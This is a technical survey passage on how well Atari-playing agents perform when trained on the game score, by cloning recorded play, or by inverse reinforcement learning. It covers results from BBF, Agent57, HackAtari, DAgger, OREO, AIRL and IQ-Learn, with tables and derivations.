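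The last row is the method from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning*, which beats the human reference in 14 games. Its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) is 107%, slightly above BBF's 104.5%. The comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues raised BBF's interquartile mean from 84% to 96% by averaging the estimates of five networks, which took about eight times as much computation. Both figures come from runs with two updates per decision, so they show an improvement over BBF under equal conditions but not a new record. Widening BBF's single network to about the same total size lowered its result to 72%.

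A language model can also write the policy as a program. In *Code to Control* (2026), such programs outscored PPO on all six Atari games tested, and writing them took 120 model calls in total. But PPO had only 100,000 decisions of training, which is very little for that algorithm, and the language model's training data probably included text about these games. This makes the result hard to compare with those of agents that learn from scratch.

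Even in this easier set, the best agents fail at some games. EfficientZero V2 scores about 100 points in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571, and zero in Freeway. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point only by crossing the whole road, and an agent that presses buttons at random will almost certainly never get across within the budget. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) addresses this by making the agent's choices nearly deterministic in that one game, so that it doesn't keep changing direction. This fix still required a person to notice that the agent would never find the reward, even though the reward is known exactly.

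### What makes a known reward so useful?

In the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), only the reward r comes from the game, and the rest is the network's own estimate. An exact reward therefore corrects the estimates whenever points arrive, and the corrections accumulate. If r were also an estimate, its errors would spread backwards through the values just as real points do.

The reward is also free and arrives at every step of training. By the time Agent57 passed the human reference in Skiing, it had received about 19.5 billion reward values.

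The rule for calculating the reward never changes, so rewards stored in the replay buffer early in training are still correct when the agent reuses them much later. BBF's efficiency depends on reusing old experience many times. If the reward were learned and kept changing, the program would have to recalculate the stored rewards or train on outdated ones.

Agent57 trains 32 policies. Besides using the score to update them, it uses the score of each completed game to decide which ones to run more often. It would need a substitute for the score in a task that doesn't have one.

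An exact reward can still be hard to learn from. Ms. Pac-Man has plenty of rewards, yet DQN and its early successors played it badly. Microsoft researchers attributed this to the complexity of the value function, since the value of a position depends on every pellet, ghost and fruit at once. They split the reward among about 160 small agents per map, one for each object, and combined the agents' preferences to choose each move. A version that also remembered successful play reached the maximum possible score of 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 games. Splitting the reward required someone to know which objects matter, so the program received more information than the score alone.

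### Rare and late rewards

The agent needs about 70 well-chosen decisions to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, and about 600 to obtain the gun required for the investigation in Private Eye. Until the agent scores its first points, every Q-learning target is 0 plus an estimate based on no information, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

Skiing is hard to learn because the reward comes so late. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the agent receives the whole result at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 1,000 decisions after the mistake has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With γ = 0.9999, the weight is about 0.90. Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 could pass the human reference in Skiing with the higher value, but that using it in every game made training very unstable.

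Agent57 handles both problems by varying what its policies aim for. Each of the 32 policies has its own γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight β for a novelty bonus. The agent trains on

score reward + β × novelty bonus,

where the bonus is higher for images unlike those it has seen earlier in the same game or in training as a whole. Policies with a large β search for new places, and those with β near 0 collect points.

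The bonus can work against the score. In Surround, the player scores a point by trapping the opponent, which also ends the round and the chance to see anything new. NGU, which uses one network for both kinds of reward, played at about random level. Agent57 uses separate networks for the score and the bonus, and plays almost perfectly. An agent "given the score" in these games therefore also gets an artificial reward, which its designers added because the score alone did not guide its exploration.

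The best results in three of the hardest games come from a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning to explore. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs many copies of a game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the copy with the highest score, breaking ties by novelty. PPO then learns to play from recordings of the best runs. It starts near the end of a recording and moves the starting point back as it improves, until it can play the whole game without resets. The table compares the method's average scores with those of MEME and of Go-Explore, an earlier method that also returns to promising states.

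| Game | Mhammedi and Cohan | Go-Explore | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 196,312 | 43,791 | 9,429 |
| Pitfall | 101,972 | 6,945 | 7,821 |
| Venture | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 |

The search must be able to restore any earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. Mhammedi and Cohan also switched off Pitfall's timer during exploration and treated any loss of points in that game as a failure.

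Agents progress more slowly without resets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games known for rare or late rewards. Wayfarer learns skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as a single action. After 200 million frames from one continuous stream of play, its median score was 69% of the human reference and its mean score was 54%. Wayfarer beat Rainbow and roughly matched DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns partly from imagined play. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall.

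### HackAtari: simpler versions of the same games

Nearly all these results come from agents tested on the game they trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on modified versions of the games. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations across 33 games, which it creates by overwriting parts of the console's memory while a game runs. For example, it can stop all the cars in Freeway or remove the monkeys and their coconuts from Kangaroo. Most of the changes make the game easier or alter only its appearance.

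The researchers tested DQN, PPO and several other designs, each trained for 200 million frames, on 17 games with one to four variations per game. Every design did markedly worse on the variations. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network and many parallel copies of the game, was a partial exception. Its average stayed above the human reference, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also had people play.

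In Pong, agents learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Relying on the paddle earns the full reward in ordinary Pong, but the agents' scores fell when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels coped better with changes of colour, but they also lost much of their score in many games when the rules changed.

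More than 120 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. The contrast with the agents is real but probably overstated, because the researchers chose games in which most agents had already done worse on the variation and in which they expected people to cope. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the agents could not.

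A high score on the true reward therefore shows that an agent plays one exact version of a game well, not that it has learned the purpose a person would see in the game. In Kangaroo, the mother is supposed to reach her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys, and trained agents prioritize punching over reaching the joey.

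## How well do agents play when they copy recorded games?

A program trained by behavioural cloning learns only from recorded play, without using the score or playing the game during training. Atari agents that learn this way from about an hour of human play per game usually score far below their demonstrators. Agents that learn from about a billion recorded decisions by a trained agent match that agent in most of the games tested.

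### Copying as a prediction problem

Cloning is supervised learning, which fits a network to examples whose answers are known. Each example pairs a situation s, usually the last few images, with the expert's action a. The network π gives a probability to every joystick action, and training adjusts its weights θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, write in essentially this form:

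L(θ) = −E[log π(a|s)],

where E is the average over all recorded pairs. If the expert moved right and the network gave "right" a probability of 0.8, the example adds −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to the total. If the network gave it 0.1, the example adds 2.30.

The loss does not weight actions by how much they matter. In Breakout, moving the paddle the wrong way is harmless while the ball is near the top of the screen but loses a life when the ball is about to land. Both errors count equally because the formula contains no reward.

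Copying recorded games is appealing because it requires only the recordings, so nobody has to build a version of the game that a program can play millions of times. However, this approach limits how well an agent can be expected to play. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that an imitator is meant to reproduce the expert's behaviour and, in general, not to improve on it.

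### How small errors add up

A cloned policy learns from the situations the expert met, but it has to act in the situations its own actions lead to. Suppose that it picks a wrong action with probability ε in the expert's situations, and that each bad decision in a game of T decisions costs 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. A mistake can lead somewhere that the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case every later decision is bad too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, so the expected cost is at most

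ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

When an agent learns by copying recorded games, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the game's length. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds this gap at T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the game and ε is the agent's average error per step in the states the expert visits. They add that the bound is tight, since the gap does grow quadratically in some problems.

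A five-minute Atari game has about 4,500 decisions. With one error per 1,000 decisions, the formula above gives more than 10,000 bad decisions, which is impossible, so the table uses an exact calculation of the worst case, in which every decision from the first mistake onwards is bad. The chance of making no mistake in t decisions is (1 − ε)ᵗ. The table compares the expected number of bad decisions in the worst case with εT, the expected number if each error does no further harm.

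| Error rate | Length of game | Errors without knock-on effects | Bad decisions if the agent never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 minutes | 4.5 | 3,512 (78% of the game) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 minutes | 0.45 | 877 (19%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 minutes | 0.9 | 3,066 (34%) |

Doubling the length of the game doubles the number of isolated errors but multiplies the worst-case damage by 3.5. Most Atari games fall between these two cases. An agent that misses the ball in Breakout loses one of its five balls, but the next serve puts it back in a familiar position.

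Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which has the expert correct the learner in the situations the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert plays, and the program trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The learned policy plays, and the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds the new examples to the old ones, retrains the policy on all of them, and returns to step 2.

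The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert plays the rest of the game. The proof starts with a game played entirely by the expert and replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u times the probability that the two disagree. If the expert can repair any mistake within 10 decisions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 leads to at most 10 × 4,500 × 0.001 = 45 bad decisions, or 1% of the game. If mistakes are irreparable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

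DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who stays available throughout training, which recordings alone can't provide. *Of Moments and Matching*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, also analyses learners that can play the game but cannot query the expert. It gives bounds of order εT² for cloning, εT for learners with access to the game, and εHT for learners with a queryable expert, where H plays the same role as u. In each bound, ε measures a different kind of mismatch with the expert, so the bounds do not show which method will score highest in a particular game.

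### Scores after copying people

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) trained cloned agents on human play in 42 Atari games. Each game had between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded decisions, or 6 to 84 minutes of play. The cloned agents were a baseline for DQfD, which first learns from the same recordings, then plays the game and trains on its score. DQfD had the higher average score in 39 of the 42 games and beat the best human demonstration in 14. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the score, because DQfD could also practise.

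*Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* reports that the baseline scored 5,134 points in Q\*bert (about 37% on the standard human-normalised scale) and 576 in Montezuma's Revenge (about 12%). In Video Pinball it scored 10,656, worse than pressing buttons at random.

The benchmark's own experiments used a network like DQN's and the two public datasets of human play, the Atari Grand Challenge and Atari-HEAD. In the table, 100% is the average of the best 5% of episodes in the Grand Challenge data, so agents are compared with good players rather than typical volunteers.

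| Game | Random play | Good human play | Best cloned agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 163 | 23,464 | 9,692 | 41% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,740 | 1,812 | 38% |
| Space Invaders | 159 | 1,776 | 565 | 25% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173 | 12,903 | 812 | 5% |
| Video Pinball | 22,622 | 34,880 | 21,715 | −7% |

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best result from several datasets and settings, but the order of the games is still informative. Kurin and colleagues included Video Pinball in the Grand Challenge because DQN, trained on the score, played it much better than people did, and Montezuma's Revenge because it was very hard for DQN. Cloning reverses that order, because a recording shows the way to the hard-to-find first key in Montezuma's Revenge, while good play in Video Pinball depends on timing that the cloned agents failed to learn.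 Kurin and colleagues' own agents do not add to this evidence, because they were trained with DQfD, which uses the score.

The quality of the recordings mattered more than their number in some games. In Q\*bert, the cloned agent barely beat random play when it learned from all the volunteers, but it passed 20% when it learned only from their best 5% of episodes. In Space Invaders, training on the two best episodes gave a score of 193, and training on all 905 gave 190. But Q\*bert scores dropped sharply when the agent learned from fewer episodes than the top 5%, and in Ms. Pac-Man, training on all the episodes gave 774 points, compared with 515 for the best two.

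The researchers partly corrected for human reaction time by pairing each button press with an earlier image. A shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds, gave the largest gains on the Grand Challenge data, while two frames worked best for Atari-HEAD, where the game paused between presses.

The benchmark also covers six newer games, with an hour of recordings for each. No cloned agent reached 15% of human level in any of them, and only two clearly beat random play. In the driving game BeamNG.drive, the agent accelerated and steered in the right direction, but it often hit the walls and could not recover.

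### Causal confusion

In these experiments the training loss kept falling long after the scores had stopped improving, so better prediction did not always mean better play. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), one reason is that a network learns which features occur with an action but can't determine from recordings whether a feature caused the action or resulted from it.

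Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light coincides with braking in the recordings, a network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives the car itself, the light only comes on after it brakes, so it never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

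The same problem arises in Atari because players hold a button for many frames. If an expert repeats the previous action in 90% of decisions, a policy that always repeats the previous action predicts the expert correctly 90% of the time, but it keeps taking the same action in its own games. de Haan and colleagues tested this in Pong, Enduro and UpNDown by drawing the previous action as a small number on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the number. In Pong, the network trained with the number predicted held-out expert actions better but scored fewer points.

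Past actions leave traces even without the artificial number on the screen. The stacked images that show a ball's direction also show how the agent's paddle has just moved. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the previous action.

Covering the on-screen score stops an agent from reading its reward, and it also removes a cue that can spoil imitation. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), policies trained on Pong images with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible, while policies trained on ordinary images did poorly in both cases.

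### What the remedies gained

de Haan and colleagues compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally describe separate features, such as the positions of the ball and the paddles. They train one network that can work with any subset of these features. The agent then plays test games with different subsets, and the program favours the features whose use goes with high scores. In Pong and UpNDown, this brought the agent back to the level it reached from similarly compressed images without the number. The compression itself had cost some points.

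However, choosing the subset requires the game's score. The agent needs only the total for each test game, not a reward at every step, but an imitator is supposed to do without even that. The researchers also tried asking the expert for labels instead, but this did not work in the Atari games.

The 2021 paper's method, OREO, learns without the score or practice. A separate network first learns to compress the images into 512 codes, which tend to correspond to objects such as paddles, digits or background. During cloning, the program picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them, so the policy can't depend on any single kind of object. The researchers tested OREO on 27 games with demonstrations from the last stage of a DQN agent's training. The table also gives results for two simpler methods. Dropout hides random units of the network, and DropBlock hides random patches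 of the network's internal image.

| Human-normalised score over 27 games | Plain cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action shown: median | 44.1% | 47.4% | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Previous action shown: mean | 73.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% | 105.6% |
| Unmodified games: median | 46.7% | 53.3% | 47.7% | 53.6% |
| Unmodified games: mean | 82.0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 114.9% |

OREO's advantage is clearest in its mean score. In the unmodified games, its median score is almost the same as ordinary Dropout's. In a typical game, OREO scored about seven percentage points higher than plain cloning, near half of human level.

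Causal confusion can't explain all of the remaining shortfall. OREO scored 5.4 in unmodified Breakout, slightly below plain cloning's 6.4 and far below the human tester's 30.5. The main experiments gave the agents only a single image, which doesn't show the ball's direction. But the researchers also tried four images in eight games with the previous action displayed. The extra images lowered plain cloning's median from 62.7% to 56.6% and raised OREO's from 72.9% to 76.7%.

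The researchers also found that prediction accuracy on held-out recordings did not track the score in Pong. Anyone using cloning without access to the game therefore can't reliably tell which version of the agent is best.

Researchers still have no general fix for these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), a robotics paper, reviews cases in driving, robot manipulation and other tasks. It finds that, apart from the expensive option of questioning the expert during training, each case has needed its own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work in another. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and some attribute the failures to the change in situations that DAgger addresses.

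### Was the problem too little data?

Hester and colleagues' largest recording contained about 75,000 decisions. Tuyls and colleagues collected around a billion for each of eight Atari games, equal to about two years of continuous play. They recorded agents that they had trained with PPO, using the game score as the reward. They then trained networks of the same general type, with 1,000 to 5 million weights, to copy these agents, and measured how performance changed with the amount of training computation.

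Both the loss and the score improved smoothly. For a given amount of computation there was a best size of network, and the score followed the pattern

R = 1/(aCᵞ + b),

where R is the average return of the best network, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and γ are constants fitted separately to each game. (This γ is an exponent, not the discount factor.) With γ negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows, and the score levels off at 1/b. In seven of the eight games the cloned agents reached the expert's average score, and only in Space Invaders did they fall short. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that a billion decisions may even be more than most Atari games require.

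This is strong evidence that copying does not have to produce the low scores of earlier cloned agents. In these games, lower loss also went with higher scores, unlike in the experiments on causal confusion. However, the choice of games helped, because all eight give points frequently. The researchers excluded Montezuma's Revenge because its points are rare and dropped Double Dunk because they could not train a good expert for it.

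The result is less informative about learning from people. A PPO agent sees the same images as its imitator, has no human reaction delay and can produce as many recordings as researchers want. Cloning it closes the gap with training on the true reward almost by construction, because the PPO agent was itself trained on the true reward. A person who wants an agent to do something new has no such demonstrator. Tuyls and colleagues did not use human recordings, so their experiments can't show whether the improvement came from more data or from an expert that was easier to copy.

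According to the 2020 benchmark, researchers reached proficient human level in the strategy game StarCraft II by cloning alone, using a large collection of human play.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, agents trained on a very large number of recorded decisions can still fall short of the expert they copy, even when that expert is a computer program. Tuyls and colleagues trained agents to copy AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules, using up to 55 billion recorded decisions. The best of these agents scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. The recorded games averaged 17,274, and human players average about 127,000. An agent that trained on the game's score after copying the recordings reached 10,588.

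The researchers expect their NetHack agents to level off well below the expert, AutoAscend, which tracks events from far back in the game and uses details that earlier imitators did not receive. Giving the network a longer memory lowered its prediction error, with large gains up to about 4,096 steps. More examples can't replace information that the expert uses and the learner doesn't have. The 2026 robotics paper describes a different limit, in which the network can reproduce part of the correct answer exactly by copying its input. More data will not remove this shortcut, because it solves the training problem perfectly.

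### When practice helps an imitator

Recent theory offers an explanation for these mixed results. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that long games favour interactive learning less than researchers had thought. If the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, cloning need not get worse as games get longer. The quadratic bound still holds, but it assumes a fixed error rate per decision, and longer games provide more examples, which can lower that rate.

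The result fits the Atari scaling experiments, in which the expert and the imitator were similar networks looking at the same images. It no longer holds when the learner can't represent the expert's policy, and the resulting loss in performance can again grow with the length of the game. Human demonstrations are probably such a case, because a person remembers earlier rooms and reacts late, while a typical Atari network sees only the last four images. The same paper names three ways in which practice can still help. It can make up for a policy that is hard to represent, let the expert rate actions instead of only showing which one to take, and let the learner seek out useful situations.

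In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues study learners that cannot follow the expert exactly. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze where an obstacle blocks the expert's route. Cloning the expert is little use there, because the learner needs a different path. Practice helped most when it started from places along a route the robot could take, rather than from places the expert had visited. They prove that, under certain conditions, such local practice is enough to avoid compounding errors without searching the whole maze, but they have not shown this for Atari.

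An agent that practises without a score needs some other way to tell good play from bad, and one option is to learn a reward from the demonstrations. Swamy (2026) argues in *Efficient Interactive Learning* that this can also make better use of limited data than copying actions does, because judging play can be simpler than playing well. In Pong, for example, a rule that recognises a won point is much shorter than a policy that wins one, so a few recordings may be enough to learn the rule even if they are too few to learn the policy. The advantage disappears when a good reward function is as complicated as a good policy.

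## How well do agents play when they infer a reward from recorded games?

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a recording of a game as evidence of what the player was trying to achieve. In 2018, agents using this method scored few or no points in Atari games. Since 2021, some have matched the trained agents they learned from in several games, although most of those trained agents scored below the human reference.

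### Many rewards explain the same play

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the expert's play optimal, but many reward functions would. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so all policies, including the expert's, are optimal. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best policy unchanged. Recordings may not distinguish between more plausible rewards either. A Breakout player who never misses the ball might want to break bricks, clear the wall or just keep the ball in play. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are. Different policies can also fit the same recordings, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation*.

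An early method narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, quantities that a person chooses in advance, such as bricks broken and balls lost. If the agent's average feature totals equal the expert's, its return does too, whatever the weights are. But many policies can produce the same totals, and the method gives no reason to prefer one.

### Maximum entropy

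Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random policy that matches the expert's totals, so that the agent has no preferences beyond those in the recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show that this policy has the form

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum covers all possible actions a′. Here Q is a "soft" action value, which gives credit for randomness as well as for reward. The value of a whole situation is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)). If "right" has a value of 2.0 and "left" a value of 1.0, and there are no other actions, the policy moves right 73% of the time and left 27% of the time, and V is 2.31.

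The same formula models the expert as a player who makes a mistake less often the more reward that mistake would lose. Under this model, the all-zero reward no longer fits the recordings. An expert with nothing to gain would choose at random, taking each of Breakout's four actions a quarter of the time. If the recorded player moves towards the ball in nine decisions out of ten, a reward for returning the ball makes the recordings far more probable than the all-zero reward does.

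To fit the weights, the program alternates between finding the soft policy for the current reward and updating the weights. Each update raises the weight of every feature that the expert collects more of than the agent does and lowers the other weights. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, so that nobody has to choose features. Finding the policy takes the most computation, because the program must solve a new reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes.

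The reward remains partly ambiguous. Adding the same number c(s) to the value of every action in situation s leaves the action probabilities unchanged but changes the implied reward by c(s) − γc(s′), where s′ is the next situation. Bayesian methods therefore keep a range of reward functions and give each a probability. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small grid in which an agent can reach its goal through a square of uncertain reward or go around it. Using the average estimate, the agent values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for the uncertainty, the value of the shortcut falls to 2.7 and it goes around.

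### Adversarial imitation, step by step

Adversarial imitation avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new reward. It improves the policy and the reward in turns, a little at a time. The best-known version is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), from 2016:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program records the situations and actions.
2. A classifier trains on a mixture of the agent's play and the expert's. For each pair of situation and action, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert.
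3. The program turns D into a reward. One choice is log D − log(1 − D), which gives 2.2 for D = 0.9, zero for D = 0.5 and −2.2 for D = 0.1.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO updates the policy to collect more of this reward.
5. The program returns to step 1 and continues until the classifier can no longer tell the two players apart.

Burnwal and colleagues show that, for an ideal classifier, the reward in step 3 equals log(μ_expert/μ_agent), where μ is how often each player produces the pair. The agent therefore gains by doing more of what the expert does more often than it does. In practice, the program always updates the policy before the classifier is ideal.

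If the agent ends up playing exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is zero everywhere. The classifier has done its job, but it leaves no reward function that could train another agent. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) solves this by restricting the classifier to the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where f(s, a) is the learned reward, a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action. Suppose that the expert moves right 75% of the time in some situation and the agent only 25% of the time. With f = log 0.75 ≈ −0.29, the classifier gives D = 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, so the agent should move right more often. When the agent also reaches 75%, D falls to 0.5, but f is still −0.29. For an action that the expert takes 5% of the time, f would be −3.0. The network f therefore still ranks the actions after training.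 In the ideal case it equals the action's advantage over the policy's average play.

### The experiment of 2018

AIRL worked well on simulated robots. On five such tasks, its average score is 79% of the expert's, according to the *Benchmark Summary* of imitation, an open-source library that includes AIRL. The original program took a short list of numbers as input and produced continuous movements. Tucker and colleagues adapted it to video games by using convolutional networks, the usual design for images, for both the policy and the reward. They also replaced its reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, and called the result CNN-AIRL.

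The expert was a PPO agent trained on the true reward, and the learner received eight of its games. CNN-AIRL scored some points in Catcher, a simple non-Atari game in which the player gains a point for each falling block the paddle catches and loses a point for each one that hits the ground. In Enduro, it scored zero, the same as random play.

The researchers then made three changes. They trained the classifier on the agent's play from several recent rounds instead of only the latest 1,024 steps. After each classifier update, they rescaled the rewards to keep their average and spread constant. They also tried compressing the images for the reward network with an autoencoder, a network trained to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, so the researchers designed one that assigns each pixel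 to one of a few types of object.

With these changes, the best versions came close to the expert in Catcher, although results varied widely between runs. In Enduro, the improved versions scored some points, while the expert scored more than 400. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

Even a perfect copy of this expert would have reached only about half of the usual human reference score of 860.5. The experiment could show whether inverse reinforcement learning matches a trained agent, but it was unlikely to produce human-level play in that game. A later paper, *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), also reports a large shortfall in an Atari experiment, where CNN-AIRL scored 1,200 points and the expert, trained with Dreamer-v2, scored 22,300.

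### Which explanations hold up?

Tucker and colleagues gave several reasons why video games were harder than simulated robots, including the size of the input. Four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a demanding simulated humanoid task. But DQN learns from the same images when it has the true reward, so image size alone can't explain the failure. DQN also receives millions of rewards, while the reward network had to learn from eight games. Size probably wasn't the main obstacle, because compressing the images made no difference to the scores in Catcher and mattered less in Enduro than the larger set of agent play.

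Rewards in video games are also abrupt. A shot that misses its target by a pixel earns nothing, whereas a robot's reward often rises smoothly as it approaches a goal. Tucker and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but their results in Catcher suggest it isn't the main cause. The reward in that game is just as abrupt, because a block either touches the paddle or doesn't, yet the improved method came close to the expert.

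A third difficulty is that a game may have several equally good ways to play. One expert might dodge an obstacle to the left and another to the right. A crude reward network could learn to give both moves about the same value in the same position, and the agent might then waver and crash. This probably mattered little in 2018, because all eight games came from a single trained agent. It matters more with recordings from many people. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that standard methods learn an average of their demonstrators. To correct for this, they estimate how far each player's goals differ from the shared reward and how consistently the player acts on those goals. More consistent players then have more influence on the shared reward.

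There is better evidence that the classifier overfits. With few examples, it can memorise the expert's recordings instead of learning what distinguishes good play. It then classifies anything new as not the expert's, so the agent gets no useful guidance. Tucker and colleagues tested this by showing the classifier new games by the same expert. Once the agent plays like the expert, the classifier should ideally attribute half of these games to the agent. It attributed more than half, which indicates memorisation, and adding more of the agent's play sharply reduced that share. Overfitting doesn't explain everything, though. In Enduro, the classifier overfitted less with 1,024 examples of compressed images than with about 16,000 of raw images, yet the number of examples affected the score more than compression did.

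Tucker and colleagues suggested reducing overfitting with a bottleneck that limits how much information the classifier can use about each image. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested VAIL, which adds this bottleneck to GAIL, on six Atari games. VAIL averaged 37% of the expert's score and beat the expert only in Krull. The test was extremely hard because each demonstration contained just a tenth of the play before the expert lost its first life. It shows that the bottleneck can't make up for having almost no data, but it doesn't show how VAIL would do with eight full games.

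The remaining explanation is that the reward changes during training. The agent's critic estimates future returns from rewards that earlier versions of the reward network produced, so its estimates are out of date when the policy uses them. Rescaling fixes the average and spread of the rewards, but it can't correct a change in which actions earn them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes adversarial imitation as delicate because it combines unstable classifier training with brittle reinforcement learning. Its method, ASAF, needs no separate reinforcement learning step because training the classifier directly produces the next policy.

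Tucker and colleagues did not use Q-learning, which usually scores higher than PPO on Atari games, because they expected it to be especially sensitive to a changing reward. They thought solving this problem could raise scores substantially.

### IQ-Learn: one objective over Q-values

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to use Q-learning without a separate reward network. They began with the maximum-entropy problem, written as a contest between a reward r and a policy π:

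max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The reward should be higher for the expert's play than for the agent's. The policy should collect as much of that reward as possible while staying random, where H(π) measures its randomness. The term ψ(r) penalises extreme rewards.

Both r and π can be written in terms of Q. For a given Q, the best policy is the maximum-entropy formula above, so it needs no separate training. Each Q also implies a reward, which comes from rearranging the Bellman equation:

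r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The policy's expected reward plus its randomness is simply its soft value at the start of the game, apart from a factor of 1 − γ that comes from the way the averages are defined. After substitution, only Q is left:

J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is the starting situation and φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), with α a positive constant. Training looks for the Q that makes J as large as possible. The first term raises the implied reward for what the expert did, and the square in φ keeps that reward from growing without limit. The second term lowers the value of the game as a whole, which holds down the values of actions that the expert did not choose.

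In this form, the problem has a single best solution if Q can be any function. That guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network, but the network no longer has to adapt to a classifier that changes at the same time. The agent still plays during training, and half of each training batch comes from its own games. Garg and colleagues added fewer than 15 lines of code to an ordinary Q-learning program.

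The IQ-Learn tests used 20 demonstrations per game from trained DQN agents. The last two columns normalise IQ-Learn's scores by the expert's score and by the standard human reference score.

| Game | Trained expert | IQ-Learn | Relative to expert | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 95% | 112% |
| Breakout | 376 | 320 | 85% | 1,105% |
| Space Invaders | 823 | 807 | 98% | 43% |
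| Beam Rider | 4,295 | 3,025 | 68% | 16% |
| Seaquest | 2,393 | 2,349 | 98% | 5% |
| Q\*bert | 11,496 | 12,940 | 113% | 96% |

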